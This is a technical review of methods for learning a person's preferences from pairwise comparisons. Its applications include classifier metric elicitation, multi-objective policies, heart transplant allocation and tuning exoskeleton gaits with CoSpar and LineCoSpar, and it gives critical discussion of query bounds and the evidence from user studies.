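Participants shared their screens on a video call. They started with an explanation of the task and practice questions about the charts. They then answered the comparisons for the binary search, which ran over the threshold instead of the angle. The search had a tolerance of 0.05, and a range from 0 to 1 also needs five halvings to get below this. After the search, participants answered 15 random comparisons that tested its result, without being told that anything had changed.

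The fitted utilities correctly predicted 136 of the 150 held-out answers (91%), although Ali and colleagues had no baseline to compare this with. The lowest score for any one person was 11 out of 15, and for three people every prediction was correct. Everyone gave more weight to finding cancers than to clearing healthy patients, but the ratio of the two weights ranged from 1.8 to 31.

Six of the ten participants had almost the same weights, with 0.859 to 0.875 on true positives. They might really agree, but the similarity could also come from the data. With about 350 test patients, moving the threshold can produce at most about 350 different confusion matrices, so many neighbouring thresholds look identical to the participant.

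In interviews afterwards, all participants could say which mistake was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing two matrices was easier than putting a number on how much worse one mistake was, which supports the main reason for using comparisons.

It is less clear how well they understood what they were comparing. They were uncomfortable with some of the practice questions, possibly because the flow chart ran in the opposite direction to the probabilities in those questions. After a few rounds, they tended to look only at the flow charts. Several improvements emerged from the interviews, such as showing the percentage of ill patients that the program finds and describing the financial cost and emotional harm of each mistake.

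High held-out accuracy shows only that participants chose consistently. Someone who always picked the program that missed fewer cancers, and ignored everything else on the screen, would also be easy to predict. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications*, Hiranandani's doctoral thesis, calls its user study preliminary, meant to test assumptions and check that the procedure works in practice. Finding out whether doctors would want a hospital to use the elicited weights would require a study with doctors, and with consequences they recognise.

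### More than two classes

A classifier that chooses among k diagnoses has a confusion matrix with k² entries, of which k² − k are free to vary. *Multiclass Performance Metric Elicitation* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) showed that the difficulty of learning a person's preferences among such classifiers depends on whether the person cares which wrong diagnosis a patient receives.

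If the person cares only about how many cases of each class the program gets right, their utility has one weight per class, and the problem splits into k − 1 separate binary searches. Each search uses programs that give every patient either diagnosis 1 or diagnosis i. Their achievable results form the same convex shape as before, so the search can find the ratio of weight i to weight 1. With a tolerance ε of 0.01, this took 56 comparisons for three classes and 84 for four. The number of comparisons is 4(k − 1)⌈log₂(1/ε)⌉, so ten classes would take 252.

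A doctor would find some of these comparisons strange. With three possible diagnoses, every question would involve programs that never give one of them.

A person may also care whether the program mistakes a tumour for a cyst or for an infection. Each kind of mistake then has its own weight, so three classes need 6 weights and ten classes need 90. The edge of the achievable set may now have flat stretches where many programs are equally good, so the simple search along the edge no longer works.

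Hiranandani and colleagues dealt with this by placing a sphere inside the achievable set and comparing only points on its surface. The best point on a sphere always lies in the direction of the person's weights from the centre, so finding it reveals the weights. For q weights, the direction has q − 1 angles. The algorithm finds each angle in turn by binary search, holding the others fixed, and then goes through all of them again. The method is a special case of comparison-based search in many dimensions.

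Two passes were enough at a tolerance of 0.01. They took 320 comparisons for three classes and 704 for four, and the same formula gives 5,696 for ten. The number of comparisons grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, which grows with the square of the number of classes. A person is unlikely to answer thousands of questions about confusion matrices, so for many classes the method is practical only for preferences that ignore the type of mistake.

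The sphere is centred on the result of choosing a diagnosis at random, so people would have to compare variations on a program that guesses. If the sphere is small, these options are also very similar, and the guaranteed accuracy gets worse as the radius shrinks. Unless a person's utility is linear everywhere, their answers don't show how they would compare good programs.

All of these comparisons came from simulated users. For people who usually but don't always answer correctly, the researchers suggest repeating each question and taking the majority answer. This again helps only if the repeated answers are independent.

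### Fairness, price and speed

A linear utility can't express every concern. For example, someone may want a program to be about equally accurate for men and women, and a common measure of unfairness is the squared difference between the two groups' accuracy. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to such squared terms. A smooth curve is almost straight near any one point, so the algorithm runs the linear search in several small regions and combines the slopes it finds. It needs k + 2 of these searches for k classes. Smaller regions make the straight-line approximation more accurate, but they also make the options harder for a person to tell apart. The experiments again used simulated users, which don't have this difficulty.

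A hospital may also care what a program costs and how quickly it responds, which the confusion matrix doesn't record. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) adds such attributes as extra numbers with their own weights. Its algorithm compares each attribute with the accuracy on class 1 in a separate binary search, so the number of comparisons is proportional to the number of attributes. At a tolerance of 0.001, it took 120 comparisons for two classes with two extra attributes, and 200 for three classes with three. The estimated weights matched the true ones to two decimal places.

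This result depends on knowing exactly how much accuracy the designer must give up for a lower price or a faster response. Bhateja and colleagues assumed that this trade-off followed a quarter of an ellipse, and tested the method only on synthetic data. In practice, a hospital may have five programs to choose from and no curve connecting them, so the algorithm could not build the options it needs for its questions. If the curve exists but its shape is unknown, the researchers suggest searching along it directly for the person's favourite point.

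Their method also fails for attributes that are good only up to a point, such as the length of a chatbot's answer, because these have no constant exchange rate.

Another problem is that the person answering may not be the one harmed by the trade-off they choose. A doctor may value speed because it lets them see more patients, while each patient would prefer a slower, more accurate program. The search would estimate the doctor's weights correctly, but the hospital would still have to decide whose weights to use.

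### Comparing policies by what they achieve

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as a navigation app's rule for choosing turns. We can summarize a policy, like a classifier, as a short vector containing its average result on each objective. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) uses these vectors to find the best policy for a person whose utility is a weighted sum of the objectives. The designer chooses the objectives, so this representation is also specified. The algorithm needs a model of how actions affect each objective so that it can compute the best policy for any given weights.

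Suppose one policy scores 10 for scenery and 2 for speed, while another scores 4 and 6. A person who cares twice as much about scenery as speed prefers the first policy, but that answer alone doesn't determine the weights w₁ on scenery and w₂ on speed. To measure the strength of the preference, the algorithm mixes the first policy with doing nothing, which scores zero on both. The person prefers the second policy to a 50% chance of the first, but would choose a 75% chance of the first over the second. Binary search on the probability shows that the person is indifferent at about 64%. There, 0.64 × (10w₁ + 2w₂) is about equal to 4w₁ + 6w₂, so w₁ is about twice w₂.

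With k objectives, the algorithm first has the person compare the best policies for each objective and uses the winner as the benchmark. It then computes other policies with results that are as different as possible, measures each one against the benchmark as above, and solves the resulting equations for the weights. This takes on the order of k log(k/ε) comparisons, where ε is the smallest difference in utility that the person notices.

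The guarantee on the final policy's quality is weaker. The utility lost is at most proportional to the cube root of ε, so halving the bound requires a person who can notice differences eight times smaller. Shao and colleagues don't know whether a better bound is possible.

A person can't judge a policy from a list of actions for every situation, so the researchers showed how to replace the list with at most k + 1 example journeys and their probabilities, chosen so that the average results exactly match the policy's. In one of their examples, going to the airport by road takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten but three hours if there is an accident, while the subway always takes an hour.

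This example also shows the method's main assumption, which is that a user's utility is linear in the average of each objective. The road takes 54 minutes on average, so someone who cares only about average time would choose it. But many people with a flight to catch would take the subway to avoid the risk of a long delay. Mixing a policy with doing nothing raises the same problem, because it also asks people to evaluate gambles. The designer could add the risk of a long delay as another objective, but only after realising that it matters. The paper proves its guarantees for users who follow the linear model, but doesn't establish whether people answer such questions that way.

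### What a learned representation would have to preserve

In all of these methods, the designers chose the representation, such as error rates, prices or average scores, instead of learning it. These representations have properties that a text embedding or a generator's latent space may lack.

The numbers must cover everything the person cares about. If two programs miss equally many cancers but one misses mostly those in young patients, a confusion matrix doesn't show that difference. A learned representation might separate these two programs, but it could also treat others as the same when a doctor would want to keep them apart.

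The average of two points must also represent a mixture of the two options. Tossing a coin between two classifiers gives the average of their confusion matrices, so the set of achievable confusion matrices is convex and a linear utility has only one peak along its edge. By contrast, the midpoint between two good images in a latent space may be a bad image. One remedy is to represent each model by the average embedding of its outputs. A random mixture of two models then lies on the line between them, as with confusion matrices. However, this helps only if the person's utility is linear in the average embedding.

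Finally, the algorithm must be able to build the best available option for any weights it tests. For a two-class classifier, this only requires moving a threshold. With learned coordinates, it might require training a new model for every question or using the closest existing one. The person would also have to judge the models from samples of their behaviour, because they couldn't interpret a list of unnamed coordinates.

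## Finding an optimum in many dimensions from comparisons alone

The searches over classifiers mostly assumed a linear utility, but many preferences peak somewhere in the middle of the space, such as a favourite length and tone for a chatbot's answers. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) proved that comparisons along one line at a time can find such a peak in any number of dimensions. Its examples include fitting glasses or a hearing aid, where a specialist changes a setting and asks whether the new one is better or worse.

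The theorem holds for both learned and specified representations because it depends only on the shape of the person's utility function in the chosen coordinates. A bad shape can require as many questions as a large number of dimensions does.

### One coordinate at a time

The algorithm is a form of coordinate descent:

1. Choose one of the n coordinates at random.
2. Hold the others fixed and use comparisons to find the best point along that coordinate.
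3. Move to that point and repeat.

Matsui, Kumagai and Kanamori (2014), in *Parallel Distributed Block Coordinate Descent Methods based on Pairwise Comparison Oracle*, describe the line search in full. The person compares the current option with one a step away on each side, and the step doubles until they like the result less than the current option, which gives a range that contains the peak. The person then compares the best option so far with the one halfway to one end of the range and, if the best option still wins, with the one halfway to the other end. Any winner becomes the new best option, and the range halves after at most two comparisons.

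The proof assumes that utility is a smooth hill whose downward curvature, at every point and in every direction, lies between two positive numbers τ and L. The lower limit, called strong convexity, means that the hill has no flat stretches. The upper limit, called a Lipschitz gradient, rules out sharp ridges. The paper minimises a loss, which is utility with the sign reversed, so it describes a bowl instead of a hill. The ratio L/τ, called the conditioning, is 1 for a perfectly round hill and large for a long, narrow one.

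A search that changes one variable at a time can get stuck on a sharp ridge. Suppose utility is −3|x − y| − |x + y|. At x = y = 1 it is −2, and changing x or y alone lowers it, although the maximum is 0 at x = y = 0. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) calls changing one variable at a time myopic, but notes that this method won't fail if the function is smooth and strongly convex.

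Matsui and colleagues point out that error-free answers depend only on which option is better, so it is enough for some increasing function of utility to have the right shape. The 2012 theorem also assumes that every coordinate can take any value. Jamieson's team left open the case in which the coordinates have limits, as they do in most real settings.

### Two dimensions and ten

A line search along one coordinate raises utility by at least g²/(2L), where g is the slope along that coordinate. A random coordinate has, on average, 1/n of the total squared slope, and strong convexity guarantees a steep slope wherever regret is large. Each line search therefore multiplies the expected regret by at most 1 − τ/(4nL), apart from a small error because the search stops slightly short of the exact peak. Reducing the regret from R to ε takes at most

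(4nL/τ) × log(2R/ε)

line searches. With the precision that the proof requires, each of them takes at most 2 log₂(1024 n (L/τ)³ R/ε) comparisons. The table shows what this means for reducing regret by 99% when L/τ is 3.

| | n = 2 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Line searches, at most | 128 | 636 |
| Comparisons per line search, at most | 45 | 50 |
| Total comparisons, at most | 5,760 | 31,800 |
| Comparisons that any method needs in the worst case, at least | 7 | 34 |

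The last row comes from a counting argument. On a round hill, reducing regret by 99% means getting ten times closer to the peak. If the peak could be anywhere within the starting distance, covering the possibilities takes at least 10ⁿ balls of one-tenth the radius. T answers can lead to at most 2ᵀ different results, so 2ᵀ must be at least 10ⁿ. Jamieson and colleagues proved a more general lower bound for answers that are right with a fixed probability above one half: no method can guarantee that regret shrinks faster than exp(−cT/n) after T comparisons, where c is a constant. Their algorithm achieves exp(−c√(T/n)), ignoring logarithms.

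The upper bound of 5,760 questions is impractical for adjusting two settings, but it is very loose. Matsui's team illustrate the algorithm on a function equivalent to the utility −(x² + y² + xy), for which L/τ is 3. Starting from x = y = 1 and alternating between the axes, each exact line search divides the regret by four, so four searches are enough, or 40 answers at ten comparisons per search.

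### Axes that overlap

Suppose an embedding of a chatbot's answers has an axis x for explanation length and an axis y for the number of examples, both measured from the reader's favourite values. The reader's utility is −(x² + y² + 2ρxy), where ρ measures how much the best value of one depends on the other. If ρ is 0.95, an error in the total x + y lowers the reader's utility 39 times as much as an equal error in the difference x − y.

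| ρ | L/τ | Line searches in the bound, n = 2 | Alternating line searches that reduce regret by 99%, after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 43 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 128 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 806 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 1,654 | 45 |

Every row has only two dimensions. In the last row, the first search gets the total about right but may leave too much explanation and too few examples. Correcting this requires changing both amounts at once, because changing only one makes the total wrong. Searching one dimension at a time therefore takes dozens of small steps to approach the peak, whereas a single search along the diagonal would be enough.

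Using principal components as the axes doesn't prevent this. The components are uncorrelated across the sample of behaviours, but a reader's favourite value on one can still depend on the value of the other.

If the best value on each axis doesn't depend on the other axes, one line search along each axis finds the peak even when the axes are badly scaled. For example, recording one of two axes in centimetres instead of millimetres turns a round hill into one with a conditioning of 100, which makes the bound on the number of line searches 100 times larger. Two searches are still enough, and the steeper axis needs only a few extra comparisons to reach the finer precision it requires. The same bound applies to searches in random directions, but bad scaling does slow those down. If only the shallower coordinate is still wrong, a search in a random direction removes 1/11 of the regret on average,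 compared with half on a round hill.

Matsui and colleagues' algorithm runs separate line searches along several coordinates from the same point, then searches diagonally, in the direction that combines the results. On one processor, it took about as much computing time as the original method on test functions with 30 and 300 dimensions. Running the separate searches in parallel made it about 15 times faster in 300 dimensions, but one person can't answer several series of questions in parallel.

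### Noise near the peak

Jamieson and colleagues model mistakes by assuming that a person picks the better option with probability at least

1/2 + min(δ₀, μ|Δu|^(κ−1))

where Δu is the difference in utility, and δ₀, μ and κ describe the person's reliability. If κ is 1, mistakes are equally likely however close the options are. If κ is 2, the person's advantage over guessing shrinks in proportion to the difference, as it does for small differences in the Bradley-Terry model.

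Mistakes do the most harm near the peak, where the options are almost equally good. The algorithm repeats each question until the answer reaches a set level of confidence. For 95% confidence, it uses a procedure from earlier work that needs at most 71 answers when the utilities differ by 1, but about 15,600 when they differ by 0.1. If two options are exactly equal, repeating the question never gives a confident answer. The algorithm therefore also tries a third, equally spaced point on the line. On a curved hill, if the first two points have the same utility, the third must have a different one.

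With κ = 2, no method can guarantee a regret that falls faster than √(n/T), so halving the regret takes four times as many comparisons. The proof uses many possible utility functions, each a round hill with its peak at a corner of a tiny n-dimensional cube. The hills are so similar that a person's answers would be almost the same whichever one described their utility. The algorithm guarantees a regret on the order of n√(n/T). Going from two dimensions to ten therefore multiplies the number of comparisons needed for the same final regret by 5 under the lower bound and by 125 under the algorithm's guarantee. The 2012 paper did not close this gap.

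Jamieson's team proved that regret can't fall faster than √(n/T) even if people give numerical scores instead of comparisons, with each score equal to the option's utility plus random noise. Regret can fall as 1/T with noisy measurements of the slope, but people can't report a slope.

Some later work still uses line searches. *Acceleration Exists! Optimization Problems When Oracle Can Only Compare Objective Function Values* (2024) combines random coordinate descent with golden-section search and proves results for nonconvex functions. In *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026) instead use comparisons to estimate the slope, which lets them apply standard gradient methods. They count the regret of both options in every question, since the person experiences both. For smooth, strongly convex losses, total regret over T questions grows roughly as √T,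 so the average per question falls roughly as 1/√T, even if the losses change over time.

### Locating a person's ideal point

Coordinate descent uses an answer only to narrow the current line. Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, use each answer to update all the coordinates at once. They assume that the person has an ideal point w in an existing embedding and likes items less the farther they are from it. The probability of preferring item p to item q is a logistic function of

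k(‖w − q‖² − ‖w − p‖²)

where k is higher for more reliable answers. The hill is therefore perfectly round, and only the position of its peak is unknown.

Each question divides the space with a flat boundary halfway between the two items, and the answer indicates which side w is probably on. The method keeps a probability distribution over w. It searches for a pair for which both answers are about equally likely, and whose boundary cuts across the direction in which w is most uncertain.

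If w could be anywhere in a cube of side 1 in d dimensions, the mean squared error after i answers is at least

d × 2^(−2i/d) / (2πe)

no matter how good the questions are. To allow a typical error of 0.1, this requires at least 4 answers in two dimensions and 30 in ten. With error-free answers, one version of the method takes on the order of d log(1/ε) comparisons, the best possible rate, while noise adds a term that grows with d². Here ε measures the volume of the remaining uncertainty, which can be tiny even if w is still very uncertain in one direction.

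Canal's team tested the method on a learned representation of 10,000 foods, fitted to 958,479 judgements about which foods are similar. They used four dimensions and simulated users who answered 80 questions. The method located the ideal point more accurately than asking random questions or using either of two older methods, even when the users' mistakes followed a different formula from the one built into the method. However, the researchers counted only the questions put to users, not the similarity judgements needed to build the representation.

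The method's main weakness is its assumption that preference falls off equally in every direction from the optimum in the embedding. Two dishes may be close in the embedding because both are soups, while someone choosing dinner cares mostly about whether they contain meat. Blair and colleagues found the same problem with text embeddings.

### Six goals for heart transplants

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people how the US system for allocating donor hearts should balance six goals. These include years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, transplant rates for disadvantaged patients and the distance each heart travels. The team specified the representation by choosing these goals with clinicians' help. Each question showed two sets of results for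 the whole system, and people could choose either or answer "too close to call". Earlier surveys usually asked which of two patients should get priority, which the team think confuses the system's goals with the means of achieving them.

They assumed that utility is a weighted sum of the six goals. Some restriction like this is necessary. If we know only that utility never falls when a result improves, the information needed to find the option with the highest total utility for just two people can grow exponentially with the number of goals.

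The algorithm has two phases. The first keeps track of all the weights consistent with the answers so far and chooses questions that cut through the middle of this region. It works well in practice but can stall before reaching high precision. The second starts from millions of candidate weightings, asks the person to sort a small sample of them, and uses the order to eliminate other candidates. This phase guarantees the final accuracy. Its expected number of questions grows roughly as d² log²(1/ε), while any method needs at least about d log(1/ε).

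*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026) shows how to guarantee, using cuts alone, that the remaining region's diameter shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round. The method makes one cut per dimension in each round, all at right angles to one another. Ordinary cutting methods may make several nearly parallel cuts, which can leave the region long in one direction. The proof assumes that people make no mistakes in their comparisons.

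Zilberstein's team also compared their two-phase algorithm with a binary search that handles one attribute at a time, like the earlier searches over trade-offs between classifiers. In simulations with six weights, the two methods needed about the same number of questions when answers were error-free, but the two-phase algorithm had 30% less error when answers were noisy. A bound on the number of questions needed with error-free answers is therefore a poor guide to which method will work best with people.

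The 26 participants each answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. The researchers excluded people who gave up, who stopped after an average of 8.3 questions, so 40 questions may be too many for some people.

Each participant then answered ten random questions as a test. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% without the "too close to call" responses. Many of the errors were on close pairs. Counting a prediction as wrong only if the fitted utilities differed by more than 0.1 raised the accuracy to 91.2%. Thirteen participants had also explained their choices in writing. For them, the weights predicted 82.3% of the test answers, while the best language model, given their earlier answers and explanations, predicted 79.2%.

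The researchers averaged everyone's weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting utility. In a simulation of nine months of 2019, the existing US policy achieved 66% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, and the trained policy achieved 95%. But a policy that gave each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life achieved 92%, so about nine tenths of the improvement didn't require asking anyone about the other five goals. The participants were members of academic communities, so we can't tell from this result whether patients or surgeons would prefer the new policy.

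### A random subspace in place of the full space

With hundreds of coordinates, all of these methods need too many questions. But if only a few combinations of coordinates affect the person's choices, a random low-dimensional subspace can replace the full space. Suppose a machine has three settings and only the first matters. A random line through the centre of the space passes through every value of the first setting, unless the line is at right angles to that setting's axis. Searching the line is therefore as good as searching all three dimensions, and it doesn't require knowing which setting matters. The new coordinate is chosen at random, rather than learned from data or picked by a designer for its meaning.

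*High-Dimensional Dueling Optimization with Preference Embedding* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to dueling optimisation, which finds the best option from pairwise comparisons. The algorithm searches a random subspace by choosing a short vector y and multiplying it by a random matrix A to get the full list of settings, x = Ay. The person compares the resulting options, but the algorithm models the answers using only the short vectors. For any pair in the full space, the subspace almost certainly contains a pair that would get nearly the same answer, provided the coordinates have no limits and the subspace has at least as many dimensions as affect the choice.

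The model that predicts which of two options will win is a Gaussian process, a flexible curve-fitting method that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. It takes the coordinates of both options as input, so it needs twice as many inputs as one option has coordinates. The main tests used artificial functions with 200 coordinates, only ten of which had much effect, and the random subspace reduced the model's 400 inputs to 24. After 30 initial comparisons and 50 more, the method had the lowest regret on all four functions. Changing the number of coordinates from 50 to 500 had almost no effect on its results, because the number that mattered stayed at ten.

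The method performed worse when the search range in the subspace was too small. In the three-setting example, moving one unit along the random line might change the first setting by only 0.1. A search that stays within one unit of the centre then can't reach a favourite value of 0.5. In a test on web pages described by 136 features, the best pages had extreme values, so a search from −1 to 1 in each direction of the subspace performed badly. Widening the range solved the problem, but too wide a range wastes comparisons on useless options.

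These tests used simulated users, whose preferences between web pages came from a neural network. Real people would face another difficulty, because moving in a random direction changes almost every setting at once. If the settings are raw values such as the brightness of individual pixels, most options may look like noise.

The designer must also guess how many dimensions matter. Qian, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Random Embedding for Practical Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Effective Dimension*, note that too small a subspace may not contain the best option, while too large a one loses the benefit of searching fewer dimensions. Their algorithm starts small and adds dimensions when progress stops, basing the number on how much the best score improved last time. It reuses earlier results by giving old points a value of zero on the new dimensions. Comparisons don't supply the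 score directly, so using the method with people would require estimating it from a fitted utility.

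## Exoskeleton gaits tuned along one line at a time

A walking exoskeleton is a motorised frame worn around the legs. Atalante, built by the company Wandercraft, has 12 powered joints and can walk for someone whose legs are paralysed. Engineers have no proxy measurement for its wearer's comfort. Researchers tune many other exoskeletons to reduce the wearer's energy use, but that doesn't work for Atalante because its wearer makes no effort to walk. The wearer therefore has to compare gaits, and each comparison requires walking in a new one.

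The gaits come from a library that engineers compute in advance. A few numbers, such as step length and step duration, identify each gait. The designers chose which numbers to use, so the representation is specified.

### CoSpar: one or two parameters

*Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) introduced the CoSpar algorithm, which uses a Gaussian process to estimate the wearer's utility for every gait in the library. Similar gaits get similar estimates, so each answer also provides information about untried gaits.

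CoSpar chooses the next gait by posterior sampling. It draws a utility function at random, favoring those that better fit the answers so far, and picks the gait with the highest utility under that function. Suppose gait A has an estimated utility of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and gait B has 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two estimates are independent, B has the higher utility in about 35% of draws. The wearer therefore sometimes tries uncertain gaits, but rarely ones that are almost certainly bad.

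Wearers had difficulty remembering more than two gaits, so they compared each gait only with the one before it. This also requires less walking per comparison, since 20 gaits give 19 comparisons instead of the ten they would give if shown in separate pairs.

After each gait, the wearer could also suggest a change, such as a slightly longer step. CoSpar records this as a preference for the suggested gait over the current one, although the wearer hasn't tried the suggested one. Someone may ask for a faster gait and then find it uncomfortable, so *POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022) recommends treating suggestions as noisier than comparisons.

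Three able-bodied people used CoSpar to choose among 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. After trying 20 gaits each, they walked in the gaits with the highest, middle and lowest estimated utility, in random order and without knowing which was which. All three ranked them as the model predicted, which would happen by chance once in 216 times. One of the three then repeated the test with two parameters at a time, and the ranking again matched the prediction. The test shows that the model's estimates can separate good gaits from bad ones, but not that the gait with the highest estimate is the best of the 15.

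### Why the full grid stops working

CoSpar updates its estimate for every gait on the grid after every answer. With ten values per parameter, two parameters give 100 gaits and six give a million. The Gaussian process also needs the covariance between each pair of gaits, so six parameters require a table with a trillion entries, which takes up eight terabytes at eight bytes per entry. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports tests in which CoSpar was inconveniently slow with four parameters and unusable with five or more.

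Their solution, LineCoSpar, considers only one line of new gaits at a time. The idea comes from Kirschner, Mutny and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, who used it to optimise functions that return a numerical score. LineCoSpar works as follows:

1. Take the gait p with the highest estimated utility so far, and draw a line through it in a random direction v. The candidates are evenly spaced points p + αv within the allowed ranges.
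2. Estimate utility only for these candidates and for the gaits that the wearer has already tried or suggested.
3. Draw one utility function at random, as in CoSpar, and have the wearer walk in the gait that is best according to it.
4. Ask the wearer to compare this gait with the previous one, or to say that they have no preference. They may also suggest changing one parameter.
5. Add the answers to the data, update the best gait and draw a new line.

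With ten points per line, the model covers at most 68 gaits by the thirtieth trial, regardless of the number of parameters.

LineCoSpar tries only one gait on each line, and the wearer compares it with the previous gait, which usually lies on a different line. The line only limits which gaits the algorithm considers next, so this isn't a line search in the usual sense, and worst-case bounds for methods that find the best point on each line don't apply. Kirschner and colleagues proved that their method eventually finds the overall optimum, but it searches each line more thoroughly and uses scores rather than comparisons, so their proof doesn't automatically cover LineCoSpar.

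### Tests with simulated users

Tucker and colleagues first tested LineCoSpar on the Hartmann functions, standard test problems with several peaks. In three dimensions, LineCoSpar found better options sooner than CoSpar. Searching along lines may not explain this, because LineCoSpar also replaced CoSpar's Gaussian model of mistakes with the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model, which the researchers had found to work better. CoSpar couldn't run in six dimensions, and they didn't compare LineCoSpar with any other method there.

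The simulations also used 100 random utility functions of six parameters, with the same ranges as in the planned human trials. When simulated users suggested improvements, LineCoSpar was choosing high-utility options after about 20 trials. However, the published formula for these functions simplifies to a weighted sum of the parameters, so the tests did not cover interactions between parameters or a preference for middle values, such as medium-length steps. The simulated users' suggestions were also always real improvements, so real wearers may need more trials.

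### Six people and thirty gaits

Six able-bodied people who had never used an exoskeleton then tested LineCoSpar on Atalante. LineCoSpar varied six parameters: step length, step duration, step width, step height, and how far the pelvis tilted sideways and forwards. Each person tried 30 gaits, which gave at most 29 comparisons and 30 suggestions. Afterwards, without being told that the search had ended, they compared the gait that had the highest estimated utility against four random gaits. Setup took an hour, and the walking took about another hour.

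Four people preferred the chosen gait all four times, one preferred it three times and one only once. In total, they preferred it 20 out of 24 times (83%), which is very unlikely to be luck.

Random gaits are easy to beat, though. If someone walked in 30 random gaits and could reliably pick their favourite, that favourite would, on average, be better than 97% of further random gaits. People make mistakes, so a real random search would do less well, but the trial didn't include one. Its results show that LineCoSpar found better-than-average gaits for most participants, but not whether searching along lines, or using a model, found them any faster than trying gaits at random.

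The researchers also looked for a physical formula that could replace the questions. For each of the six participants, they fitted a measure of balance and movement to the other five people's choices and used it to predict that participant's. It predicted between 62.5% and 100% of the choices for five participants but only 12.5% for the sixth, who liked gaits that kept the body's weight over the feet. One formula is therefore unlikely to suit everyone. Wandercraft designed Atalante for people with paraplegia, but none took part, and their preferences may differ from those of the participants.

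### What the line restriction gives up

A random line changes all six parameters at once. If the wearer likes a gait with longer, slower and wider steps, their answer doesn't show which change they liked, or whether they would like longer steps only when they are also slower. Later lines combine the parameters in other proportions, and because the Gaussian process is fitted to all the answers so far, it can gradually separate these effects. But it can learn about interactions only from successive lines, and 29 comparisons leave most combinations untested.

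Most lines also pass far from the best gait. With two parameters, the closest point on a random line is typically still 71% as far from the best gait as the starting point was. With six parameters, it is 91% as far. *BOIDS* (2024) presents a later search method, for functions with numerical scores, that is meant to address this weakness by searching along directions learned from earlier results. It reports that Kirschner's method doesn't match recent alternatives in practice, and suggests two possible reasons: the directions are random, and a single line contains few candidates.

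Every line in LineCoSpar passes through the current favourite, so wearers spend most of their time near gaits they already like. This is good for comfort but provides little information about the rest of the space. In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) wanted to map preferences more widely. They replaced the line with 500 gaits picked at random from a grid of 1,750, and chose the most informative of these while avoiding gaits that seemed likely to feel unsafe. Three people each walked in 40 gaits, which varied in four parameters, and rated them as very bad, bad, neutral or good. They could also compare each gait with the previous one.

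The resulting maps showed how parameters interacted. All three people strongly disliked gaits in which the pelvis tilted little both forward and sideways, but they disagreed about step length and duration. The maps were only roughly accurate. On the last ten gaits, which the researchers used as a test, most predicted ratings were within one category of the real ones. Predicting "neutral" every time would be equally close for any gait that the wearer didn't rate as very bad.

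### Why correlated parameters can help

Like random subspaces, random lines work better if only a few combinations of parameters matter. Suppose a wearer cares only about walking speed, which is step length divided by step duration, and prefers 0.15 metres per second. Their current gait is too fast, with steps of 0.16 metres that take 0.9 seconds. They could reach the preferred speed by shortening the steps to 0.135 metres, lengthening the duration to 1.07 seconds, or changing both by smaller amounts. Almost any line through the current gait therefore contains a gait at the preferred speed, unless speed barely changes along the line or the line reaches the edge of the allowed range too soon.

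If the wearer also has a favourite among the gaits with the right speed, the good gaits form a ridge with a peak. Changing one parameter at a time is slow on a ridge, and random directions can be faster. In the earlier example of explanation length and number of examples, with ρ = 0.95, alternating between the two axes removes about 10% of the remaining regret per search. Searching in a random direction removes at least 14% on average, because some lines run close to the ridge. With six parameters, fewer random lines would run close to it.

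Tucker and colleagues expected such a pattern, suggesting, for example, that people who prefer short steps may also prefer quick ones. Across the six gaits LineCoSpar chose, the correlation between step length and duration was 0.77, though six people are too few to rule out chance. The correlation also describes differences between people, so it would make the search for one person's gait easier only if that person's favourite duration changed with step length, which the trial didn't test separately.

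### Trials in 2025 and 2026

More recent trials have used exoskeletons that assist people who can already walk. These trials adjust the force that the motors apply during each step, again through parameters that the designers specified. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) describes one such trial on a treadmill, in which participants made 12 comparisons and then completed a further round to check the result. The researchers chose the number and timing of the comparisons in a pilot study so that people wouldn't get tired or forget the options.

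Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, searched without using lines. They tuned six parameters, the timing and strength of the hip motors' force at three points in each step. Their algorithm fits a cloud of candidates to the settings people have tried, with more weight on those they seem to like. If good settings combine early timing with a strong push, the cloud stretches in that direction, so the search can follow a ridge. One candidate in ten is drawn from the whole space to keep the search from getting stuck on a local peak.

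Five people, all familiar with the device, made 20 comparisons per search at each of three walking speeds. A session took about 20 minutes. The participants then compared the optimised setting with others, which were again random, and chose it 90.7% of the time. Most of its losses were to settings that resembled it. The rate is higher than LineCoSpar's 83%, and the search took fewer comparisons, but the devices, parameters and participants were different, so the result doesn't show that the cloud is better than lines.

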